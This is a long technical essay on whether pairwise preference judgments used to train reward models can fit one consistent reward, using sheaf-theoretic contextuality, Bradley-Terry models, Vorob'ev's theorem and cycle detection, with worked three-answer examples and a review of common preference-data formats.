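# Testing whether context-specific value judgments fit a single consistent reward

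## What it means for local judgments not to fit together

Developers of language models collect large numbers of judgments about which of two answers is better. Each judgment covers only a few answers and comes from a particular person or model following particular instructions. To train on the judgments, a developer usually reduces them to one score per answer. But even if the judgments agree wherever they concern the same answers, there may be no set of scores that reproduces them all, and this problem is easy to miss. Mathematicians study this kind of failure, where pieces match locally but do not fit together into a whole, in sheaf theory and applied topology, and physicists study it in the foundations of quantum mechanics. Their methods also work on preference data.

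The smallest example needs three raters and three answers, A, B and C. One rater sees A and B and prefers A, another sees B and C and prefers B, and the third sees A and C and prefers C. No two raters contradict each other, because any two have only one answer in common and so never compared the same pair. But no ranking of all three answers can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

Sargsyan (2026), in *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts*, uses this case to show that comparing sources two at a time can miss a conflict. Such a comparison does reveal an ordinary clash. If one source ranks A > B > C (writing > for "above") and another ranks C > D > A, they put A and C in opposite orders. Both kinds of conflict can arise wherever no source sees every option. For instance, a program committee gives each reviewer only some of the submissions, and a search engine ranks only the pages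 in its index.

### Contexts, overlaps and gluing

A context is a set of judgments collected together. The example has three contexts, one per rater, covering the pairs {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. In other datasets, a context might be a batch of items, or everything that raters judged under one guideline or criterion. An overlap is what two contexts share, and it is where they can be compared. The contexts {A, B} and {B, C} overlap only in B.

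Comparing judgments from different contexts requires a restriction map, a rule that reduces each context's judgments to the overlap. For rankings, the map removes the answers outside the overlap and keeps the rest in order, so A > B > C restricted to {A, C} becomes A > C. Restricting "A over B" to B leaves only B, with nothing to rank it against, which is why the three raters cannot clash. When each context supplies a probability distribution over ratings, the map sums the probabilities over all possible ratings of the answers outside the overlap.

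A global section is a single assignment to everything that matches the given data when restricted to each context. Here it would be a ranking of A, B and C that yields each rater's judgment when one answer is removed. Gluing means combining local judgments that agree on their overlaps into a global section. The three raters' judgments agree on every overlap, but they do not glue because no single ranking produces all three.

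A presheaf assigns possible data to each set of items, with restriction maps that cut the data on a set down to a smaller set. Cutting down in two steps must give the same result as cutting down in one. A sheaf is a presheaf in which data that agree on overlaps can always be glued into exactly one piece of data on the whole. Tables of scores have this property. If one context records 3 for A and 5 for B, and another records 5 for B and 1 for C, the combined table records 3 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C. Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, call the property "quite trivial" for data of this form.

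Rankings lack this property for two reasons. The three-rater judgments cannot be glued at all, while "A over B" and "C over B" can be glued in two ways, because A and C may come in either order. *Connecting Quantum Contextuality and Nonlocality* (Sheng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) illustrates the first problem with the Penrose triangle, a drawing of an impossible object made of three bars. If "over" means "looks closer to the viewer", each corner of the drawing gives a sensible order of two bars, but no order of all three bars fits every corner.

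Applied work uses the word "sheaf" more loosely. It attaches data only to the contexts and their overlaps, and any such assignment with its restriction maps counts as a sheaf, with no gluing condition to verify. This usage is convenient, but Sargsyan points out that it can mislead. If "global section" means only that each rater has a ranking and that neighbouring raters agree on what they share, then the three raters' own judgments already qualify, and a program that counts disagreements on overlaps returns zero. The failure appears only when one merges the raters into a single point and looks for a ranking that extends all their judgments. Sargsyan's test for such a ranking, which is easy to do by hand, draws an arrow for every judgment from the preferred answer to the other one. A common ranking exists exactly when no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. A result of no inconsistency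 from sheaf software may therefore mean very little until one knows whether the program checked for agreement on overlaps or for a single ranking that extends all the judgments.

### Why training usually assumes one score per answer

In this field, a policy is the language model itself, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a given prompt. A reward model is a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes how the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses both. Developers first train the language model on example answers. They then collect pairs of answers in which a labeler has marked one as better, and fit a reward model to those pairs. Finally, they adjust the policy to produce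 answers that the reward model scores highly.

Much of the appeal of a single number is that an optimizer needs one quantity to increase. An older argument comes from the theory of choice. Preferences are complete if they settle every comparison, and transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. If preferences over a finite set of answers have both properties, some reward function ranks the answers in the same order. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert traces the use of a single number to a 1947 theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives a single utility function from these two conditions and two more. Lambert doubts that the conditions hold for human labelers, whose preferences drift, depend on framing and can become intransitive when the choice is complex.

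Labelers also disagree with each other, and with themselves on another day, so the developer needs a formula with chance in it. Nearly always this is the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Writing r(A) for the reward of answer A, it sets

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of ln 2 (about 0.69) gives the better answer a 2/3 probability of winning, and a gap of ln 3 (about 1.10) gives it 3/4. Equivalently, the log-odds of A over B (the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing) equal r(A) − r(B). The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

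Zeng and colleagues describe a model of the labeler that yields this formula. The labeler perceives each answer's reward plus a random error, independent from answer to answer, and picks the answer with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve but is skewed, the choice probabilities match the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Fitting a reward model then means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

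According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), many of the proposed replacements for this formula, including models with several reward dimensions, still reduce everything to a score or a weighted sum before deciding, and so they keep transitivity. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) states that no model of the Bradley-Terry type can represent A over B, B over C and C over A each with a probability above one half. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. Even a careful rater might choose A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its clarity, and C over A because C is half as long. Such cycles are one reason some newer methods train a policy without any reward.

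### Three readings of "one consistent value"

A set of preferences can be consistent in three senses. In the strictest, they fit a single reward without error, so each answer has one number that is the same in every context, and every judgment favours the answer with the higher number. A weaker sense allows a single reward with random error, as in the Bradley-Terry model. In the third, the preferences fit a population of rewards, which is a probability distribution over single rewards, as if each judgment came from a randomly drawn rater with fixed, orderly values.

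Three answers are enough to distinguish them. Suppose many raters compare each pair of answers, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 2/3 of the judgments.

A single reward applied without error cannot produce these judgments, because it would give the same verdict every time, and here a third of the judgments go the other way. Nor can a single reward match the majority on every pair, because the majorities form a cycle. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, give the exact condition for matching every majority, which psychologists call weak stochastic transitivity. If A wins at least half the time against B, and B wins at least half the time against C, then A must win at least half the time against C.

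For a single reward with random error, add up the log-odds around the circle. Under the Bradley-Terry model the total is

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0,

whatever the rewards are. In the data each preference has odds of two to one, so each of the log-odds is ln 2 and the total is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. No choice of rewards can produce that, and collecting more judgments with the same proportions only makes the misfit more certain. (Log-odds attached to compared pairs in this way form what topologists call an edge flow.)

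A fitting program will still run on this data without reporting an error. The three answers play identical roles in the data, so the best fit gives them equal rewards and predicts an even split on every pair, even though the raters had a clear preference in every comparison.

A population of raters, each with their own reward, fits the same data exactly. Suppose a third of the raters rank A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A beats B with 2/3 of the raters. By the same count, 2/3 prefer B to C and 2/3 prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their judgments are pooled.

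If the probability of each preference rises from 2/3 to 3/4, no population of consistent raters, however large or varied, could produce all three probabilities. Any ranking satisfies at most two of the three preferences, because a ranking that satisfied all three would be circular. The average number of these preferences that a rater holds therefore cannot exceed 2. But that average equals the sum of the three probabilities, which is now 2.25.

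Abramsky (2014), in *Contextual Semantics*, gives the general rule that if N statements cannot all be true together, their probabilities add up to at most N − 1. This is because at least one statement is false on every occasion, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. Song and colleagues write the triangle case as P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1, which is the same bound rearranged. For up to five answers, checking this inequality on every triple, in every order, is enough to determine whether a population exists. For six or more, the inequalities are still necessary but no longer sufficient.

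The distribution over rankings can also describe one person, whose ranking varies from one moment to the next but is transitive at each moment. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the same inequalities to single people's repeated choices among five items, with up to 15 choices per pair. Song and colleagues use the same idea for language models, taking the probabilities from the model's output.

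The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of a population, since each draw of the random errors puts the answers in a definite order. Data that no population fits therefore rule out Bradley-Terry too, but data that rule out Bradley-Terry may still fit a population, as the 2/3 triangle does. Song and colleagues note that majorities can be free of cycles even when no population fits the data, and can form a cycle when one does. Suppose that A beats B in 90 percent of judgments, B beats C in 90 percent and A beats C in 60 percent. The majorities give the ranking A > B > C. But in any population that matches the first two figures, at most 10 percent of raters fail to rank A above B and at most 10 percent fail to rank B above C, so at least 80 percent must rank A above C. No population therefore fits the observed 60 percent, even though the majorities contain no cycle.

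In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward model with a weighted collection of reward models, each of which yields its own policy. They choose the collection so that, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer one answer equals the share of annotators who prefer it. Three reward models are enough to do this for the 2/3 triangle, but no collection of any size can match the 3/4 triangle exactly, so the developer has to look for an explanation other than the diversity of raters.

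A population of raters that fits the pairwise shares need not be the real one. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many different mixtures of rankings can give the same shares on every pair. If every pair among A, B and C splits evenly, half the raters may hold A > B > C and the other half C > B > A, or all six possible rankings may be equally common. Comparisons of two answers at a time cannot distinguish these cases, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that distinguishing them requires rankings of three or more answers.

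The other caution is that the argument against a population assumes the raters for each pair come from the same population. If a platform happened to send the comparisons of A and C to raters with different tastes, that would explain the 3/4 triangle. Abramsky places the equivalent condition on the physics experiments, where a source that could determine which quantities get measured could produce any statistics. I would trust a failed test more if the platform had assigned raters to pairs at random.

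### Where the ideas come from

Nicolas de Condorcet described the oldest part of this idea, the circle of majorities, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates it with the same equal thirds that reproduce the 2/3 triangle. In the twentieth century, the economist Kenneth Arrow extended the analysis from majority voting to all methods of combining rankings. He proved that with at least two people and at least three options, no method satisfies all five of a set of plausible-looking conditions. Topological social choice, a field that Chichilnisky opened in 1980, studies which continuous aggregation rules can exist, a different question from the one here.

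Physicists came to the problem through hidden variables, the idea that a particle carries a predetermined result for every measurement one might perform on it. *Quantum nonclassicality as a marginal problem* (Svozil, 2026) traces the question to George Boole, who asked in 1862 what conditions the frequencies of logically related events must obey. Two theorems from the 1960s limit what hidden variables can do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Kochen-Specker Theorem* describes both. Bell's theorem shows that no local hidden-variable model can match the statistics of quantum mechanics. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker's theorem shows that certain sets of quantum quantities cannot be assigned values at all if each value must be independent of what else one measures. In Abramsky's version of Bell's argument, two experimenters, Alice and Bob, each read one of two bits. Four statements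 about whether their bits match cannot all be true, so the probabilities should add up to at most 3. Quantum mechanics gives 1, 3/4, 3/4 and 3/4, which add up to 3.25, and experiments have confirmed such predictions. The excess of 1/4 is the same as in the 3/4 triangle. Two further results restated the problem in terms of tables of data. Vorob'ev proved in 1962 that distributions which agree on their overlaps can fail to combine only if the contexts form cycles. Arthur Fine showed in 1982 that, for experiments like Alice and Bob's, a local hidden-variable model exists exactly when a single joint distribution does.

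Abramsky and Brandenburger's 2011 paper expressed both theorems in terms of sheaves. Their contexts are sets of measurements that can be performed together, and data are contextual when the distributions agree on every overlap but have no global section, that is, no joint distribution over all the measurements. The contextual fraction, a later refinement, measures the share of the data that no joint distribution can explain. Chris Isham and Jeremy Butterfield had already described the Kochen-Specker theorem with presheaves, as Sheng and colleagues note, but the 2011 version needs no quantum mechanics and so is easy to apply in other fields. *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (2015) finds the same pattern in databases whose tables match on shared columns without coming from one large table, and in "Liar cycles", where each sentence in a list says the next one is true, except the last,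 which says the first is false. *Contextuality and the Weak Axiom in the Theory of Choice* (2015) applies it to choice, where a global section means that what a person picks does not depend on the menu. Meanwhile, applied topologists were using sheaves to combine readings from sensor networks and to model how opinions spread. In 2011 Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye published HodgeRank, a method that separates the part of a set of pairwise comparisons that a ranking can explain from the cyclic part.

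## Encoding a dataset and checking that it could show an inconsistency

Before testing a dataset for inconsistency, an analyst has to decide what the judgments measure, what results each judgment can have, and which judgments belong to the same context. These decisions alone can determine the test's outcome, even for a set of nine judgments.

### One dataset, three encodings

Suppose a developer has three answers, A, B and C, to one prompt and shows them to raters two at a time. For each pair, one rater follows a guideline about accuracy, another a guideline about clarity and a third a guideline about brevity. Each rater scores both answers from 1 to 3, where 3 is best.

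| Batch | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 2, B 1 | A 3, B 2 | A 1, B 3 |
| B and C | B 2, C 1 | B 3, C 2 | B 1, C 3 |
| A and C | A 2, C 1 | A 3, C 2 | A 1, C 3 |

Nine judgments are too few for statistics, so let each cell stand for a third of a large group of raters.

The score encoding treats the answers as the things measured, the scores as the outcomes and the batches as the contexts. Abramsky describes physics experiments this way, with measurements in place of answers, and points out that relational databases have the same form. Each batch is a table, each answer is a column, and each rater's scores are a row. A global assignment gives A, B and C one score each. A global section is a probability distribution over such assignments that reproduces all three tables.

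In the example, every answer receives 1, 2 and 3 equally often in both of its batches. The data therefore have marginal agreement, which means that an answer's own score distribution is the same in every context containing it. Yet the data have no global section. B gets 1 whenever A gets 2, C gets 3 whenever B gets 1, and A gets 1 whenever C gets 3. A rater who gave A a 2 in every batch would therefore also have to give A a 1, which is a contradiction. Likewise, starting with A at 3 leads to A at 2, and starting with A at 1 leads to A at 3. No fixed set of three scores is compatible with all three batches, so the contextual fraction is 1, the highest possible value.

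*On Contextuality as a Feature of Logic and Probability Theory* (2026) calls this the strong form of contextuality. There is no way to pick one recorded pair of scores from each batch so that the three pairs agree on the answers they share. In the weak form, such picks may exist, and they always combine into one set of scores for all the answers, but the batches' probability distributions don't combine into one joint distribution, even though they agree on their overlaps.

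The winner encoding treats each pair of answers as one thing to measure, and the outcome is the answer with the higher score. A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in two-thirds of the judgments. A population in which two-thirds of raters hold A > B > C and one-third hold C > B > A gives exactly these shares, so the data now pass. (A single Bradley-Terry reward still misses slightly. Odds of two to one for A over B and for B over C imply four to one for A over C, and the data have two to one.)

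In the ranking encoding, each context is a rater or a guideline, with a ranking of the answers it covers. Grouping the judgments by guideline gives A > B > C for accuracy and clarity, and C > B > A for brevity. Sargsyan counts the pairs of contexts whose rankings clash on the answers they share. Two of the three pairs of guidelines clash. If each of the nine raters is a context instead, only 6 of the 36 pairs clash, because raters from different batches share only one answer and two rankings can't clash on a single answer. Sargsyan also proves that the order in which contexts are merged doesn't affect the result. Merging accuracy with clarity leaves the ranking A > B > C, and adding brevity leaves no ranking.

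The three results are compatible. Each guideline ranks the answers consistently, but different guidelines rank them differently, and a mixture of the guidelines explains which answers won. The scores are inconsistent because the raters graded each answer relative to the one shown beside it. For example, under the accuracy guideline, B gets 1 beside A and 2 beside C.

Which encoding to use depends on what the developer will do with the data. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer and stores any ratings separately. Relative grading does little harm there, but it matters much more if the developer trains a reward model to predict the scores themselves. With the ranking encoding, the developer must also decide which contexts ought to agree, because someone who already expects accuracy and brevity to conflict would learn little from confirming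 it.

### A test that every dataset passes

Suppose instead that all the raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences are as far from a ranking as data can be, but they still pass the consistency test under the winner encoding as described so far.

A global assignment only has to specify a winner for each pair, so choosing A for the first pair, B for the second and C for the third is valid and reproduces the data exactly. For any dataset, drawing each pair's winner independently, with the recorded shares as probabilities, gives a joint distribution that matches all of those shares. This works because each pair is its own context, so no pair appears in two contexts whose data could conflict.

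Shavit (2026), in *Binding-Motivated Contextuality*, identifies this trap in experiments on perception. With one variable per context, a joint assignment always exists, so the only possible inconsistency is the lack of a ranking. A ranking also requires transitivity, which a general-purpose contextuality program doesn't impose because it doesn't treat its variables as comparisons. For three answers, there are 8 ways to name a winner for every pair, and 6 of them are rankings. For four answers, 24 of 64 are rankings, and for five, 120 of 1,024. The analyst has to exclude the assignments that are not rankings, which a later section does in a linear program.

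Another way to make the pairs overlap is to go back to measuring answers and give the winner of each pair a 1 and the loser a 0. This is worse, because no fixed marks can ever fit, whatever the raters thought. With three answers and only two possible marks, at least two answers must have the same mark, but those two also met in a batch where one got 1 and the other got 0. The test would show the strongest possible inconsistency even if the raters had flipped coins.

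When the choices are not evenly split, the marks also shift between batches, and the analyst has to correct for the shift. Shavit works out what a standard correction gives. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of judgments favouring A over B, B over C, and C over A, and let each q = 2p − 1, so that q is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. The corrected score is

2 − (|q₁ + q₂| + |q₂ + q₃| + |q₃ + q₁|),

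and any value above zero counts as contextual. Coin flips score 2, which is the maximum. The 2/3 triangle from the previous section scores 0, the 3/4 triangle scores −1 and the unanimous cycle scores −4. The order is backwards. Shavit proves that, apart from borderline cases, this encoding flags exactly those choices that a mixture of rankings can explain. The problem is not confined to invented examples, since seven of the eight published forced-choice datasets that Shavit recomputed have this form.

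As a remedy, Shavit proposes an experiment, not yet run, that would collect two separate judgments per pair, each against a fixed outside standard. For language model answers, a rater could judge whether each one meets the guideline, and both could pass or both could fail. Random responses would then produce no false alarm. Raters might still compare the two answers, as the raters in the table evidently did, and Shavit concedes that no score in the design can distinguish that habit from a real change in how the items appear.

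### When two judgments concern the same item

So far, B has counted as the same answer whether it appears with A or with C. One could object that "B as an alternative to A" and "B as an alternative to C" are different answers. But if the analyst relabels every answer this way, no two contexts share an item. Independent draws can then reproduce any data, so the test can no longer detect an inconsistency.

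Philosophers studying rational choice have met the same difficulty. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs an example from John Broome's 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. Maurice would rather stay home than go to Rome, would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay home. These preferences form a cycle if staying home is a single option. Maurice explains that staying home would look cowardly if he turned down a mountaineering trip to do it, but not if he turned down Rome. If "home" is therefore two options, his preferences fit a consistent ranking, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

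Broome worries that if people may split options as finely as they like, transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choice. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović discusses the same warning, that redescribing outcomes to protect the requirements of rationality can leave those requirements vacuous.

Broome offers two ways to limit the splitting. One is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other is to let people list as many outcomes as they like but require them to be indifferent between any two that lack such a difference. Either way, splitting an item needs more justification than a change in someone's choices. In an example of Amartya Sen's, a guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but chooses the small apple over the big one out of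 politeness. Splitting the big apple into two outcomes is justified here, because taking the last one from a host is different from taking one when the host loses nothing.

The hard case for preference data is a rater who prefers answer a to answer b when only those two are available, but prefers b to a when c is also available. niplav's *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* lists this among the inconsistencies that a directed graph of preferences cannot encode. Such a graph can include an arrow from a to b and another from b to a, but it cannot record which options were available each time, so the reversal looks like ordinary indecision. The ranking encoding keeps this information because each menu of options is a context, and the two rankings disagree on the order of a and b, the options they share.

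Whether to count that clash depends on why the rater switched. Suppose answer a contains a wrong dosage, and the rater noticed only when answer c gave the right one. Answer a had the same text both times and was equally bad, so on Broome's principle the two judgments concern one item, and the analyst should keep the clash as a real error. But suppose the rater first judged a as an explanation for a six-year-old and then as one for a nurse. The audience is a good reason to prefer one answer to another, so "a for the child" and "a for the nurse" should be separate items.

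For most datasets, the principle implies that the other answers in a batch are no reason to value an answer more or less. A chatbot usually shows its user one answer, and the user never sees the others that were on the rater's screen. The other answers do matter when a product displays several suggestions side by side, because a suggestion that repeats another is worth less.

Mamou describes a more permissive alternative to Broome's principle, proposed by James Dreier. Under this proposal, Maurice is rational as long as he would also prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering if that comparison could arise. Mamou objects that this hypothetical preference is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. Someone might have the same cycle for a different reason, such as getting homesick in Rome, and fail Dreier's test while seeming just as reasonable. Another person might pass it by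 coincidence. Mamou thinks decision theory starts from a given description of the options and provides no way to check whether that description is right.

The tests here have the same limitation. They can show that judgments are inconsistent for a given list of items, but not that the list is correct. An analyst who draws up the list after seeing the result can get either verdict. It is much safer to fix the list beforehand and write down the reason for every split. (One method in a later section does label every judgment by its context, but it also limits how far the copies of an item may differ.)

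### Comparisons that form no loop

Even with sensible items, the pattern of comparisons may make it impossible for the dataset to show an inconsistency. In the comparison graph, each answer is a point, and a line joins every two answers that someone compared. If the lines form no closed loop, some single reward fits the judgments no matter which answers people preferred.

To find it, give any one answer a reward of 0, move along a line to the next answer, and add or subtract the log-odds recorded there. Suppose 3/4 of raters prefer A to B and 2/3 prefer B to C. Setting r(A) = 0 gives r(B) = −ln 3, or about −1.10, and r(C) = −ln 3 − ln 2, or about −1.79. The Bradley-Terry model then matches both shares exactly. It also predicts that A beats C six times out of seven, but nobody compared A with C, so nothing in the data can contradict it. (If raters are unanimous on a pair, the log-odds are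 infinite, and a very large gap in reward has to do.)

A population of rankings also always fits, because the winners cannot form a cycle when the lines between compared options contain no loop. Only a single reward without random error can still fail to fit, since two raters may disagree about the same pair.

If raters compared m pairs among n answers, and the graph of comparisons has c separate pieces, it contains m − n + c independent loops. Each loop gives one condition that the log-odds must satisfy, and so one chance to fail. Comparing all three pairs among three answers gives one loop, and comparing all six pairs among four answers gives three.

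Short loops are more useful than long ones for ruling out a population of rankings. The bound in the previous section limits the sum of the shares around a loop of k answers to k − 1. The shares exceed that limit only if they average more than 2/3 in a loop of three, 3/4 in a loop of four and 9/10 in a loop of ten. If a dataset has only long loops, a good deal of inconsistency could therefore go undetected.

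### Vorob'ev's theorem and the Graham reduction

Scores require a different criterion, because a context can contain more than two answers and supplies their joint distribution. The answers and contexts form a hypergraph, a graph in which a single edge can join any number of points. Each answer is a point, and each context is an edge joining the answers in it.

*Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions* (Vorob'ev, 1962) proves that a set of distributions with marginal agreement can lack a joint distribution if and only if the contexts form a cyclic hypergraph. Where two contexts share several answers, marginal agreement here means that the joint distribution of all the shared answers is the same in both.

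Acyclicity has several equivalent definitions, and the easiest to use is a procedure that the computer scientist Marc Graham devised in 1979 for databases. It repeats two steps for as long as either applies:

1. Delete an answer that appears in only one context.
2. Delete a context that lies entirely inside another.

If nothing is left at the end, the design is acyclic. The order of the steps makes no difference.

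Suppose the contexts are {A, B, C}, {B, C, D} and {D, E}. A appears only in the first context, so we delete A. This leaves {B, C}, which we also delete because it lies inside {B, C, D}. E appears only in {D, E}, so we delete E, and then delete the remaining {D] because it too lies inside {B, C, D}. Only {B, C, D} is left, and each of its answers now appears in just one context, so we delete them all. The design is therefore acyclic, and the scores cannot show an inconsistency of this kind, however many raters take part.

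Another design has the contexts {A, B}, {B, C}, {A, C} and {C, D}. D appears only once, so the procedure deletes it. This reduces {C, D} to {C}, which is also deleted because it lies inside {B, C}. That leaves {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. Every answer now appears in two contexts and no context lies inside another, so the procedure stops. The design is cyclic, and an inconsistency could occur among these three contexts.

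The comparison graph of the acyclic example contains a loop, since A, B and C are all compared with each other. The loop causes no trouble because each rater scored all three together. Adding a batch {A, B, C} to the nine judgments would also make their design acyclic, but it would not make the raters consistent. Marginal agreement would require the new batch to match the scores of every pair, which no scores can do, so the conflict would appear as an open disagreement on an overlap.

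Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, give a proof that shows how the joint distribution comes about. In an acyclic design one can add the contexts one at a time so that each new context meets all the earlier ones inside a single one of them. For the contexts {A, B} and {B, C}, the formula is

P(a, b, c) = P(a, b) × P(b, c) / P(b),

which makes A and C independent once the score of B is known.

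The formula, applied to the first two rows of the table, gives three equally likely sets of scores for A, B and C: (2, 1, 3), (3, 2, 1) and (1, 3, 2). C scores higher than A in two of the three, but in the table's last row A scores higher than C in two cases out of three. The first two batches are therefore consistent with each other, and the conflict arises only when the third is added. Swapping A and C in the last row would make the scores fit perfectly, even though the winners would then form the 2/3 triangle, whose majorities are cyclic. Whether the majorities form a cycle therefore doesn't show whether the scores are consistent.

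Vorob'ev's theorem concerns probabilities, and in 1983 Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved the corresponding result for database tables. Atserias and Kolaitis generalize both results to any data that attach an amount to each combination of outcomes, provided that two nonzero amounts never add or multiply to zero. The amounts can be probabilities, numbers of raters, or a yes or no for whether a combination ever occurred. The same designs are safe in every case, so an analyst can run the Graham reduction before deciding how to summarize the data. Amounts need to match only up to an overall factor, so batches can have different numbers of raters.

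For the other direction, Atserias and Kolaitis show that every cyclic design contains one of two patterns once some answers are removed. The first is a ring of four or more pairs, each sharing an answer with the next. The second is a set of three or more answers in which each context leaves out one. For both patterns, they construct data that agree on every overlap but have no joint distribution. For example, when three answers A, B and C are marked pass or fail, A and B always get the same mark, B and C always get the same mark, and A and C always get different marks. The second pattern matters for ranking tasks because a developer who shows raters every possible set of three out of four answers has built a cyclic design and may not notice.

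A joint distribution may not exist if the design is cyclic. An acyclic design guarantees one only if the marginals agree across contexts, and in real ratings they often don't.

### What common kinds of preference data can show

Lambert describes several formats that developers use to collect preferences. The table shows whether data in each format could reveal that no single reward fits, even allowing for random error, or that no population of rewards fits.

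| Format | Can a single reward fail? | Can a population fail? | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison per prompt | No | No | A third answer and the two missing pairs |
| One full ranking or list of scores per prompt | No | No | Separately judged pairs |
| Several full rankings of the same answers | Yes | No | Rankings of overlapping subsets |
| All pairs judged separately | Yes | Yes | Random assignment of raters to pairs |
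| Arena votes, with models as the items | Yes | Yes | The same mix of prompts for every pair |
| Thumbs up or down on one answer | No | No | Ratings of two or more answers together |

Anthropic's early work on Claude used the first format. A labeler compared two answers and marked one of eight points from "A much better" to "B much better", with no option for a tie. If the developer collects nothing else for a prompt, its comparison graph is a single line between two answers. Even a million such prompts produce no loops, because their lines are all separate. A reward model may still fit the data badly, but that would be because raters disagree about a pair or because the model is too limited to assign the necessary rewards. The eight-point scale doesn't add loops, since it only affects how large the gap between two rewards should be.

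To make this format testable, the developer needs a third answer to the same prompt and separate judgments of all three pairs. Several raters should judge each pair, because a population of rewards predicts the share of judgments favoring each answer, and one judgment is too few to estimate that share reliably. A random sample of prompts is enough to show how common the problem is.

Pairwise comparisons taken from one labeler's ranking can't contain a cycle, no matter how many answers were ranked. Four answers per prompt give six pairs and three independent loops, and nine answers give 36 pairs and 28 loops, but none of these loops can show an inconsistency if all the pairs come from one ranking. The same is true when a developer derives pairs from a single list of scores, as in the UltraFeedback dataset, which pairs highly rated completions with low-rated ones. The format guarantees that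 such data has no cycles, so their absence isn't evidence that the rater is consistent.

When several labelers each rank the same four answers, their majority preferences may form a cycle, and their combined choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. But each labeler's ranking is consistent, so the data always fit some population of consistent raters. To collect data that could rule out such a population, the developer has to split the task, for instance by giving each labeler only two or three of the four answers.

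In Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two models and can declare a tie. Whether these votes can show an inconsistency depends on what counts as an item. A leaderboard treats each model as one item, whatever the prompt. Many pairs of models are compared, so the comparison graph has many loops, and the votes around a loop can be inconsistent. A reward model scores particular answers to particular prompts. When those answers are the items, each vote links two answers that appear in no other vote, so no other vote can contradict it.

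A cycle among models can also appear when every user has consistent standards. Suppose users mostly compare models X and Y on programming, Y and Z on poetry, and X and Z on medical questions. X might beat Y, Y might beat Z, and Z might beat X because each pair was compared on a different subject. By Broome's principle, "X on programming" and "X on medicine" are different items, since the subject is a good reason to prefer one model to another. Using the same prompts for every pair, or drawing each pair's prompts at random from the same pool, removes this explanation.

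The analyst must also decide how to encode ties. With three models and three possible results per pair, there are 27 combinations, and only 13 of them are rankings if a ranking allows ties. A user who sees no difference between X and Y, and none between Y and Z, should see none between X and Z either, so an analyst who drops ties or counts each as half a win is testing something slightly different.

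Single votes on single answers, such as the thumbs up or down in the Allen Institute for AI's demos, leave almost nothing to test. Each context contains only one answer, so independent draws for each answer reproduce the data, and an analyst can find at most that an answer's approval rate changes between settings. Interfaces that ask people to pick the best of several images allow a better test, because each pick ranks one image above all the others on the screen, though it doesn't order the rest. These rankings can form a cycle when different screens share images.

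All of this requires records that many datasets lack. Once a developer has reduced the judgments to chosen and rejected answers, nobody can tell which answers a rater saw together, which guideline applied or whether the same person judged the next pair. If a dataset keeps those three facts with every judgment, analysts can try all three encodings later with almost no extra work.

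## Testing pairwise comparisons for cycles

When the comparison graph contains loops, the judgments around a loop can contradict each other. The direction of each preference is enough to determine exactly whether a ranking fits the judgments. If analysts also record the strength of each preference, they can measure how far the data are from fitting any set of scores.

### Looking for a directed cycle

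Sargsyan's test from the first section draws an arrow from each preferred answer to the other one and looks for a cycle. One way to do this is to repeatedly delete an answer that no arrow points to, along with its arrows. If this deletes every answer, the order of deletion is a ranking from best to worst that satisfies every judgment. If some answers can't be deleted, each of them has an arrow pointing to it from another remaining answer. Following those arrows backwards eventually leads to the same answer twice, which makes a cycle.

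Suppose three raters each rank three of four answers, and their rankings are A > B > C, B > C > D and C > D > A. Every answer has an arrow pointing to it, so the procedure stops at once. One cycle runs from A to B to C to D and back to A. If the third rater had ranked A > C > D instead, the procedure would delete A, B, C and D in that order.

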